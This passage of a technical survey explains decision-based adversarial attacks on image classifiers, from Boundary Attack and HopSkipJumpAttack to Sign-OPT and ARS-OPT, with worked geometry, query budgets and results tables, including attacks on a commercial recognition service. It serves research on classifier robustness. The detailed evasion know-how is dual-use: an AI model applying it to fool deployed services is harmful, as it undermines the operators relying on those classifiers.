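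2. Adjust the changed picture so that it is exactly as far from the original as the current one. The result is a sideways step on a sphere around the original.
3. Query this picture. If the label is right, discard it and return to step 1.
4. If the label is still wrong, move the picture a small fraction of the way towards the original and query it again. Keep it if the label is wrong, and otherwise go back to the picture from before step 1.

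An example with only two pixel values shows why the sideways step matters. The original is at (0, 0), and the classifier is wrong wherever the first value, x₁, is above 1 (ignoring the usual limits on pixel values). The nearest errors are just past (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Suppose the attack has reached a point just past (1, 1.333), at a distance of 1.667. Moving straight towards the original would immediately bring back the right label. A sideways step along the circle to (1.2, 1.157) keeps the label wrong, and from there the attack could move inwards almost to (1, 0.964), at a distance of 1.389. A sideways step the other way takes x₁ below 1, where the label is right, so the attack discards it.

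The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the label wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. If close to half or more do, it lengthens them. It also shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed and lengthens it when too many do. With an inward step of 1% of the distance, 69 accepted moves would halve the distance. But the boundary usually looks flatter as the picture approaches the original, and the inward step has to shrink for any moves to succeed. The attack has converged when the inward step is close to zero.

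In an image with 150,528 pixel values, a random sideways step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.0026 in any one fixed direction, including straight across the boundary. Most of the step is therefore useless, and the attack needs a very large number of small steps that happen to help.

One advantage of this simple procedure is that any yes-or-no test can replace "the label is wrong". Brendel and colleagues suggest requiring that the true class not be among the classifier's few most likely answers or, for speech recognition, setting a threshold on the word error rate.

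### Distances and queries

Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks. For the fast gradient sign method, they searched for the smallest step that changes the label. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimisation to find the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, for untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 are ImageNet networks.

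| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10 and second on the other four networks. Its wide lead over the fast gradient sign method partly reflects how they were compared. The figures are squared distances, so the tenfold gap on ResNet-50 is only a 3.2-fold gap in distance, and the fast gradient sign method aims for a small ℓ∞ distance rather than a small ℓ2 distance. The results against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are better evidence, because those attacks do aim for a small ℓ2 distance. In targeted attacks, Boundary Attack's squared distances were larger than Carlini–Wagner's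 on all three networks tested, by 10% on CIFAR-10, 35% on MNIST and 74% on VGG-19.

Reaching these small distances took many queries. Boundary Attack ran ResNet-50 1.2 million times per picture on average before converging. DeepFool needed about 7 ordinary runs and 37 gradient computations, and Carlini–Wagner about 16,000 of each. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues gave, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900. An attacker who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the picture clearly looked like a tiger cat to a person, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

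The starting point seems to have little effect on the final distance from the original image. Ten runs on the same image ended at two different solutions, which were at similar distances from the original.

### Defensive distillation and a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also tried their attack on defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to stop gradient attacks. The trainer first trains a network that divides its scores Zᵢ by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

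pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A second network with the same architecture then learns, at the same temperature T, to reproduce the first network's probabilities. After training, T goes back to 1.

Suppose the scores of two classes differ by 200. At T = 100, the more likely class has a probability of 88%. At T = 1, the other class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use. The computed probabilities are then exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the loss is zero. This gradient masking reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to nearly 100% when attackers took the gradient of the scores instead.

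Changing T doesn't change which score is highest, so the vanished gradient doesn't affect an attack that uses only labels. The fast gradient sign method failed on the distilled networks, while Boundary Attack still found errors. Its median squared distance rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ on the ordinary network to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on the distilled one for MNIST, and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 13 × 10⁻⁶ for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is fair for MNIST, where the distance itself (the square root of these figures) grew by only 8%. On CIFAR-10 it grew by 52%, a noticeable gain, though far from the immunity that the gradient attacks had suggested.

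Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for more than 500 brands and one for more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but they gave the attack only the top name. They used several pictures of 100 by 100 pixels and counted any other name, or no name, as a success. For some pictures, such as ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per pixel value was about 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet. For most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of 0.03 to 0.1 per value, or 8 to 25 brightness levels, which can be visible as noise. The test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service. It gives little evidence of how often the attack works or how many queries it needs, because they chose the pictures themselves and reported neither a success rate nor a query count.

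### Estimating the boundary's direction from labels

Boundary Attack gets almost no information from the steps it rejects, while HopSkipJumpAttack uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary that points into the error region. A similar idea existed long before attacks on neural networks. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer trace it in *SurFree* to research, begun in 1997, on removing invisible watermarks from pictures by querying a detector that answered only yes or no.

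Let x be a picture on the boundary, and let φ be +1 if a query returns a wrong label (the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues draw B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and query a copy of x moved a small distance r in each direction. Their estimate is

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + r·u_b)·u_b

The attack adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead to the right label. In the sum, the parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up.

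Take the point (1, 1.333) from the example above, and suppose that the four random directions are (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The first and third increase x₁ and return a wrong label, and the other two return the right one. The estimate is therefore

¼[(0.8, 0.6) − (−0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) − (−0.8, −0.6)] = (0.7, −0.1)

The true normal is (1, 0), so four labels have found its direction to within about 8°.

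The normal is much harder to estimate for photographs. With a flat boundary, B queries and n pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is roughly √(2B/πn) when B is much smaller than n. For 100 queries and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is 0.02, so the estimate is nearly at right angles to the true normal. This cosine is still about eight times that of a typical single random direction.

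Two other errors come from the fact that the boundary isn't flat and that x isn't exactly on it. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate points along the true normal as r goes to zero. For a larger r, the cosine of the angle between them is at least

1 − 9K²r²n² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here S is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, so the boundary is where S = 0, and K limits how fast the gradient of S can change. Because the bound contains r multiplied by n, HopSkipJumpAttack makes r proportional to 1/n. But if r is much smaller than the gap between x and the boundary, all the copies land on the same side and provide no information.

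Binary search always leaves x slightly inside the error region, so more than half the copies usually return a wrong label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average answer, φ̄:

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + r·u_b) − φ̄)·u_b

If 80 of 100 copies return a wrong label, φ̄ is 0.6. Those 80 have a weight of 0.4 each and the other 20 a weight of −1.6 each, so the two groups' total weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. At the boundary, the correction leaves the expected direction unchanged. It reduces the random error when the answers are uneven enough, roughly when the expected value of φ is large compared with 1/√B.

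These rules require very precise pixel values. At an ℓ2 distance of 30 from the original, dividing by n gives an r of about 0.0002. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, that typically changes each value by about 0.0000005, while the smallest difference in an 8-bit image file is 0.0039. An attacker who can submit only ordinary image files would therefore have to use a larger r, because rounding would remove nearly all of such a small change.

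### One round of HopSkipJumpAttack

HopSkipJumpAttack also starts from a picture with a wrong label, and then repeats three stages. In round t, it does the following:

1. It uses binary search on the line between the current picture and the original to find a point xₜ just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. It estimates the normal at xₜ from Bₜ = 100√t random directions. More queries in later rounds make the estimate more accurate.
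3. It steps from xₜ along the estimated normal by ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, where x is the original. If the label there isn't wrong, it halves the step until it is.

The step moves away from the original image, but the next binary search follows a different line back and meets the boundary at a point closer to the original.

In the two-value example, the attack starts at (3, 4), at a distance of 5, and binary search brings it to (1, 1.333). The table uses the exact normal, (1, 0), instead of an estimate.

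| Round t | Boundary point | Distance | Step length | Point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.333) | 1.667 | 1.667 | (2.667, 1.333) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 0.791 | (1.791, 0.5) |
| 3 | (1, 0.279) | 1.038 | 0.599 | (1.599, 0.279) |

In the first row, the line from (2.667, 1.333) back to the original crosses x₁ = 1 at (1, 0.5), which is the boundary point for round 2. The true minimum distance is 1, so two rounds remove most of the excess distance, and a third would bring the distance to 1.015. The normal doesn't have to be exact. If the first estimate of the normal were 8° off in the unhelpful direction, the distance after that round would be 1.162 instead of 1.118.

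For ℓ∞ distances, the attack steps in the direction given by the signs of the estimated normal's entries, as the fast gradient sign method does with the gradient. It then moves back towards the original image by clipping each pixel value to within some distance of its original value.

Chen and colleagues prove that a version of the method with exact gradients converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum. The proof also requires the step length to shrink as t^−q with q strictly between ½ and 1, which excludes the 1/√t that the attack uses. The choice of 1/√t therefore rests on experiment. On a CIFAR-10 network, it did better than a step length that was constant, shrank as 1/t, or stayed a constant fraction of the distance.

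For ℓ2 attacks on an ImageNet photograph, a binary search to the precision that Chen and colleagues recommend takes about 26 queries. The attack uses nearly all its other queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. An attack limited to 1,000 queries can therefore run about five rounds, and one limited to 25,000 can run about fifty.

### HopSkipJumpAttack against Boundary Attack

Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. They gave every attack the same starting points and limited it to 25,000 queries per image. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for two of their networks.

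| Network and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
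| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000, for both kinds of attack. The gap was wider for ℓ∞ distances. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack brought around 70% of images within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from the original using 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to match that. But Boundary Attack minimises ℓ2 distance, so it is at a disadvantage in the ℓ∞ comparison.

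The experiment also stopped long before Boundary Attack would normally converge. In Brendel and colleagues' own test on ResNet-50, Boundary Attack reached an ℓ2 distance that works out to about 0.12, though on different photographs and after more than a million queries. So the comparison shows that HopSkipJumpAttack is much better when queries are limited, but not which attack would eventually find the smaller change. Limited queries are the more realistic case. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so an attacker could send 25,000 queries in 14 minutes but would need about 11 hours for 1.2 million.

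Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained hard. After 20,000 queries, the median distance was 10.95, which corresponds to a typical change of about seven brightness levels in every pixel value. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the model, reached 0.96. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class can trap the attack in a local minimum.

They also tested several defences on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On a distilled network, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, which supports Brendel and colleagues' finding with far fewer queries. Region-based classification, another defence, takes a majority vote over random points near the submitted picture, so the same query near the boundary can return different labels. This made the binary search unstable, but with a coarser search the attack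 still succeeded on 82% of digits with 2,000 queries. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on only 11.0% with 50,000 queries. An iterated gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%, so HopSkipJumpAttack's low success rate does not seem to be due only to its lack of access to gradients.

Finally, they attacked a random forest that first turned every pixel fully black or white. A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees, so it has no gradient. With the cut-off between black and white at 0.5, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

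Both attacks depend on queries close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that a service could defend against them by limiting such queries, or by returning "unknown" whenever its confidence is low, which would put a wide strip of "unknown" responses between the two labels.

### Later geometric methods

While HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the normal, the picture gets no closer to the original. Maho and colleagues plot distance against queries, and these periods appear as plateaus. Their attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate the normal. It picks a random direction at right angles to the line from the original to the current boundary point, and searches the plane that contains both. The search follows a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. If the boundary is straight in that plane, its closest point to the original lies on this semicircle, because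 the line from the original to that closest point meets the boundary at a right angle.

In the two-value example, the semicircle between (0, 0) and (1, 1.333) crosses the boundary at (1, 0), so one exact search finds the true minimum. In a photograph, a random plane contains only a small part of the normal, so each search usually reduces the distance only a little. Moving through an angle θ multiplies the distance by cos θ, so 10° reduces it by 1.5% and 30° by 13%. SurFree tests three angles on each side, starting with the largest, and drops a direction if none of the six queries returns a wrong label.

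In attacks on ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet photographs, SurFree reached an ℓ2 distance of 10 or less within 500 queries for 44% of the photographs, compared with 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack. Part of this advantage may come from SurFree's use of smooth patterns as directions, while HopSkipJumpAttack worked with separate pixel values. When SurFree also used separate pixel values, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that also uses smooth patterns, overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries.

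Tangent Attack estimates the normal as HopSkipJumpAttack does but steps in a different direction. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a half-sphere around the boundary point, on the error side, with a radius equal to the step length. HopSkipJumpAttack steps to the top of the half-sphere. Tangent Attack steps to the point where a line from the original image just touches the half-sphere, because that line crosses a flat boundary closest to the original. In the example, a step of 0.833 along the normal from (1, 1.333) leads to a new boundary point 1.237 from the original, while a step of the same length to the tangent point, (1.327, 0.567), reduces that distance to 1.087.

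Tangent Attack improved on HopSkipJumpAttack mostly in targeted attacks on ImageNet. On Inception v3, Ma and colleagues reduced the mean distance from 95.3 to 80.3 after 1,000 queries, and from 30.4 to 25.6 after 10,000. In untargeted attacks, the distance after 10,000 queries barely changed, from 7.97 to 7.79, and on ResNet-101 Tangent Attack did slightly worse than HopSkipJumpAttack. A variant for curved boundaries, which replaces the half-sphere with half an ellipsoid, had similarly small gains.

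*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) combines SurFree's semicircle with an estimated normal. It searches the plane that contains the original, the boundary point and the estimated normal, so an error in the estimate does no harm as long as it leaves the plane unchanged. The two-value example has only one plane, so even an estimate that is 8° off leads to (1, 0).

The error region in a targeted attack is often narrow and strongly curved, so following the semicircle from the boundary point can end at a poor solution. Reza and colleagues designed CGBA-H for targeted attacks. It starts from the estimated normal's side of the semicircle, moves back until it finds the target label, then searches in a straight line towards the original. The table gives their median ℓ2 distances on ResNet-50, for 1,000 ImageNet photographs per goal.

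| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 2.49 | 64.27 | 17.68 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 2.46 | 63.09 | 16.95 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 1.58 | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.86 | 78.99 | 17.26 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 0.91 | 56.01 | 9.47 |

Reza and colleagues say these results refute SurFree's claim that not estimating the normal saves queries. Their argument is convincing for larger budgets but less so for small ones, because CGBA also restricts its directions to a smaller set of smooth patterns than SurFree does. When both attacks used the same, larger set on 100 photographs, SurFree was ahead after 1,000 queries, at 8.93 to CGBA's 10.49. By 10,000 queries CGBA was ahead, at 1.19 to SurFree's 1.62. The choice of patterns affects CGBA more because the same number of labels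 gives a more accurate estimate of the normal when there are fewer dimensions to cover.

The starting picture matters too. Reza and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in the direction of each of 50 pictures of the target class, then started from the closest crossing. This took about 110 queries and reduced the starting distance, originally around 85, by more than 30.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) argue in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* that the boundary's local shape helps little while the picture is still far from the original. Their Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) instead uses the content of its starting picture, a photograph of the target class. An edge detector marks the outlines in that photograph, which probably do much to preserve the target label. TEA then blends the smoother areas towards the original, first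 across the whole picture and then in small patches, while leaving the outlines mostly intact. It keeps a change only if the classifier still returns the target label.

Across four ImageNet networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance to the original by 60%. The next fastest attack, AHA, which uses the results of earlier queries to choose new ones, needed 845. After 400 queries on ResNet-50, TEA's median distance was 48.8, compared with 71.5 for AHA and 88.2 for HopSkipJumpAttack. A distance of 48.8 still typically changes each pixel value by 32 brightness levels, which is easy to see. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore use TEA for the early part of an attack and switch to CGBA-H once progress stalls.

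## Finding the shortest direction with OPT and Sign-OPT

OPT, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2018, searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original picture, whereas Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack move a picture along the boundary. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in one direction, estimates which way to turn to shorten it, and repeats. Sign-OPT, from 2019, does the same search with far fewer queries, and two groups of attacks from 2025 build on it.

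### The boundary distance as a function

For an original picture x with true label y, the boundary distance in direction d is

g(d) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ·d/‖d‖) ≠ y

A targeted attack requires the label to equal the chosen one. g depends only on the direction of d, so g(2d) = g(d). If no allowed picture in direction d has a wrong label, g(d) is infinite. Once the attack has found a direction d with a small g(d), the adversarial picture is x + g(d)·d/‖d‖.

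Unlike the label, g usually has a slope that a minimiser can follow. In the two-value example from the previous section, the original is at (0, 0) and the classifier makes errors wherever x₁ is above 1, so g(d) = ‖d‖/d₁ whenever d₁ is positive. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), g is 1.667, and it falls smoothly to 1 as the direction turns towards (1, 0).

But g can also jump. Suppose the classifier is also wrong inside a small disc of radius 0.1 around (0, 0.5). A ray from the original that just touches the right-hand edge of the disc reaches an error at a distance of 0.49, while one that just misses it continues to the main boundary, at a distance of 5.

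*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which g has a well-defined slope. The classifier must label the original correctly, g(d) must be finite, and the network's scores must vary smoothly with the picture. The gap between the true class's score and the highest other score must also be changing as the ray crosses the boundary. A ray that only grazes the disc does not meet this last condition. Many networks consist of linear pieces with kinks between them, so their scores are smooth almost everywhere, but not at the kinks.

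### How OPT turns the direction

OPT measures g along its first direction with a coarse search followed by a binary search. It starts each later measurement from the previous value of g, moving outward or inward by 1% at a time until the label changes, and then runs a binary search inside that 1% interval. If the boundary is at a distance of 5 and the attack needs g to within 0.0001, the binary search takes nine queries, and finding the interval takes a few more. This local search can miss a nearer error, such as the disc above, so in practice OPT follows one stretch of the boundary.

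To estimate the slope, OPT draws a random vector u from a normal distribution and measures g again in a slightly changed direction:

ĝ = [(g(d + βu) − g(d))/β]·u

Here β is 0.005. The attack then updates the direction with d ← d − ηĝ, choosing the step size η by trying several values.

In the two-value example, take d = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0.8, −0.6). Adding 0.005u to d gives the direction (0.604, 0.797), and g falls from 1.667 to 1.656. Dividing the change in g by 0.005 gives a slope of −2.2, so the attack turns towards u. With η = 0.1, the new direction is (0.776, 0.668) and g is 1.32.

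Because the formula divides by 0.005, it multiplies any measurement error by 200. If each of the two distances in the example were off by 0.001, the slope could be off by 0.4. OPT therefore needs many queries to measure distances precisely. A photograph has far more than two dimensions, so one random vector gives a very noisy estimate. Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20 vectors.

If the slope of g can't change faster than some fixed rate, OPT provably needs at most on the order of n/δ² rounds to bring the average squared slope down to δ², where n is the number of pixel values. A weaker result, with a limit of n²/δ³ rounds, allows corners in g but not jumps. Neither result guarantees that OPT finds the shortest direction, because the slope is also zero at a local minimum.

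### Results on networks and boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with Boundary Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. On MNIST, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,000. The gain was smaller on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where OPT reached 4.71 after 127,000 queries and Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack did better, reaching 0.221 after 141,000 queries, while OPT reached 0.230 after 187,000. They concluded that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries, which fits the MNIST results but overstates the others.

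They also attacked gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees have no usable gradient, but OPT needs only labels, so it ran on them without modification. For a boosted-tree MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.09%, the average distance was 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. On the convolutional network, which had an accuracy of 99.5%, the smallest average distance OPT found was 1.01. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, found 0.99 on the same network, so a poor search doesn't explain OPT's larger distance there. The trees seem to be much easier to fool than the network, despite their similar accuracy. OPT also worked on trees trained on HIGGS, a set of particle-physics measurements, so it isn't limited to images.

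The main convergence theorem doesn't cover these attacks. The trees compare pixel values with fixed thresholds, so their boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners, where the slope of g changes abruptly. Cheng and colleagues plotted g for a small tree model with two inputs and found it continuous. That is some reason to expect the method to work, but they don't prove that g is continuous for larger models.

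### Sign-OPT

OPT uses most of its queries to measure how much g changes. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a single query to find only whether g rises or falls. The attack moves along the changed direction d + βu to the old boundary distance g(d) and submits the image at that point. If the label is wrong, the boundary must be nearer in the new direction, so g has fallen. If the label is right, the attack treats g as having risen, which could be incorrect if the ray passes through a separate error region closer to the original.

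The old distance in the two-value example is 1.667. At that distance in the direction (0.604, 0.797), the picture has x₁ = 1.007, so the label is wrong and g has fallen. Changing d by the same amount the other way gives x₁ = 0.993 and the right label.

Sign-OPT does this for Q random vectors and combines the answers:

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ s_q·u_q

where s_q is +1 if g rose and −1 if it fell. It then turns the direction as OPT does and measures the new g by binary search. The sign here is that of the change in distance. The fast gradient sign method instead takes the sign of every entry in the gradient, and a later group of label-only attacks searches over directions made of such signs.

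Cheng and colleagues use Q = 200 trial directions. If measuring g takes ten halvings, at one query each, measuring it along all 200 directions takes about 2,000 queries, while finding only the signs takes 200. Both methods also need about ten queries per round to measure g along the current direction.

The cost of using only signs is that a trial direction that shortens the distance by a lot gets the same weight as one that barely shortens it. Ma and colleagues calculate how much accuracy remains. If the trial directions are at right angles to each other, the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope is

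(2(Q − 1)/π + 1)/n

Exact slopes along the same directions would give a squared cosine of Q/n. For Q = 200, the numerator is 128 with signs and 200 with exact slopes, so using only signs reduces the typical cosine by about 20%. On a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, it falls from 0.036 to 0.029. Ma and colleagues describe this as a significant sacrifice of accuracy, but it is small compared with the saving in queries. OPT could measure only 20 exact slopes with the number of queries needed for 200 signs, which would give a cosine of about 0.012.

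The loss is small because random directions are about equally useful. Cheng and colleagues also tried SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector that agrees with all 200 signs, and it performed almost the same as the simple sum.

The table gives average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on 100 pictures from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 queries | ImageNet, 30,000 queries | ImageNet, 160,000 queries |
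|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 3.12 | 0.78 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| OPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

On ImageNet, Sign-OPT found adversarial images closer to the originals with 30,000 queries than OPT did with 160,000. With 4,000 queries, Sign-OPT's average distance was 23.19, worse than the 16.69 of Guessing Smart, a version of Boundary Attack that favours certain kinds of random change.

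Cheng and colleagues also report that Sign-OPT beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where that attack's average distance was 0.25. This result is probably due to how they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 2018 paper on OPT tuned the Carlini–Wagner attack separately for each picture and reached 0.10 on the same kind of network, which is better than Sign-OPT's 0.13.

HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT performed about equally in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original. Their similar performance is unsurprising, because both attacks query many random points close to one boundary point and add up the directions according to the labels.

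The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT is weak, so support for the method has to come from experiments. The theorem assumes that the slope of g is bounded and changes at a limited rate, and that the errors in the estimate have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. After T rounds, its bound on the expected slope is of order √(n/T) + n/√Q, where n is the number of pixel values and Q is the number of trial directions. The second term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer, and it is large when Q is 200 and n is in the thousands.

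### Slopes from surrogate models

An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute the slope of the surrogate's own g without querying the target. Ma and colleagues use binary search on the surrogate to find the distance λ₀ at which its label changes in direction d. They keep λ₀ fixed and define h(d) as the surrogate's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, at the picture x + λ₀·d/‖d‖. On the surrogate's boundary, h is zero. If turning d makes h negative, the picture at distance λ₀ is inside the error region, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. They prove that the gradient of h is proportional to the slope of the surrogate's g wherever the conditions given earlier hold. Backpropagation computes the gradient of h in one pass. The resulting direction is called a prior, meaning a guess made before querying the target.

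Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of their two attacks, makes all the directions perpendicular and treats the prior as one more trial direction, with the same weight as each random one, which makes poor use of a good prior. Even if the prior points exactly along the true slope, combining it with 199 random directions gives an estimate whose cosine with that slope is only 1/√200, or 0.07. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, 200 random directions alone would give 0.20. For such a picture, Ma and colleagues calculate that one prior helps only if its cosine with the true slope is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

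Prior-OPT weights the prior by how much it actually shortens the distance. Each round with one prior has three steps:

1. Use one query for each of 199 random directions and add them up by sign, as in Sign-OPT.
2. Measure g precisely along the prior and along the combined random direction, using binary search on the target.
3. Add the two directions, each multiplied by its measured slope.

At ten queries per binary search, this takes 219 queries instead of Sign-OPT's 200. If the prior has a cosine of 0.1 with the true slope for a photograph of 150,528 values, the expected accuracy is about 0.10, compared with 0.029 for Sign-OPT. A useless prior gets a weight near zero and does little harm. By Ma and colleagues' formula, Prior-OPT should beat Sign-OPT on such a photograph whenever the prior's cosine is above about 0.002. These theorems concern the accuracy of one estimate and don't give the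 attack's convergence rate.

The experiments covered eight ImageNet networks and used 1,000 pictures, with up to 10,000 queries per picture for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Success depended heavily on the surrogate. Against ResNet-101, a single prior from the closely related ResNet-50 reduced the mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries from Sign-OPT's 4.75 to 2.16, and five surrogates reduced it to 1.61. The same single prior reduced the distance only from 9.90 to 9.63 against Swin Transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50. Adding a second surrogate, the transformer ConViT, reduced it to 4.90.

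Against another transformer, ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 did worse than Sign-OPT, ending at 5.20 compared with 4.57. So the threshold of 0.002 is too optimistic in practice. It comes from comparing estimates with the same number of directions and exact measurements, which leaves out the additional queries and the errors in each binary search.

Random directions are still necessary even with good surrogates. In targeted attacks on the GC ViT network, a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used only the ResNet-50 prior stalled at a mean distance of 51.0 despite additional queries. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, reached 13.2 after 20,000 queries.

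A surrogate is less helpful in targeted attacks because the target class may not appear along d in the surrogate, even when it does in the target model. When this happens, Ma and colleagues use another wrong class that does appear along d in the surrogate. The resulting prior is a guess about a different boundary, which may be one reason Prior-OPT loses its lead in longer targeted attacks.

### Accelerated search with ARS-OPT

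Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT use each slope estimate for one update and then discard it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, instead accumulate the estimates over many rounds. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent. It keeps a current direction d and a second vector m, the momentum, which starts equal to d. Each round works as follows:

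1. Mix the two vectors into a lookahead direction, d̃ = (1 − α)d + αm, where the attack computes the weight α afresh each round.
2. At d̃, combine random directions by sign into one direction v, as in Sign-OPT, and measure the slope of g along v.
3. Take a small step from d̃ against this slope to get the new d.
4. Change m by a much larger multiple of the same estimate.

Step 4 multiplies v by 1,180 because, with 200 random directions and 150,528 pixel values, v averages only about 1/1,180 of the true slope. The scaled estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one round. Some of the noise cancels because m adds up estimates from many rounds. PARS-OPT is the same attack with priors from surrogate models.

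Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the accelerated algorithm, the expected gap between the current distance and the shortest one shrinks as 1/T² after T rounds. Their bound for Sign-OPT shrinks more slowly, as (ln T)/T. The 1/T² proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. Convexity means that the value of g halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points.

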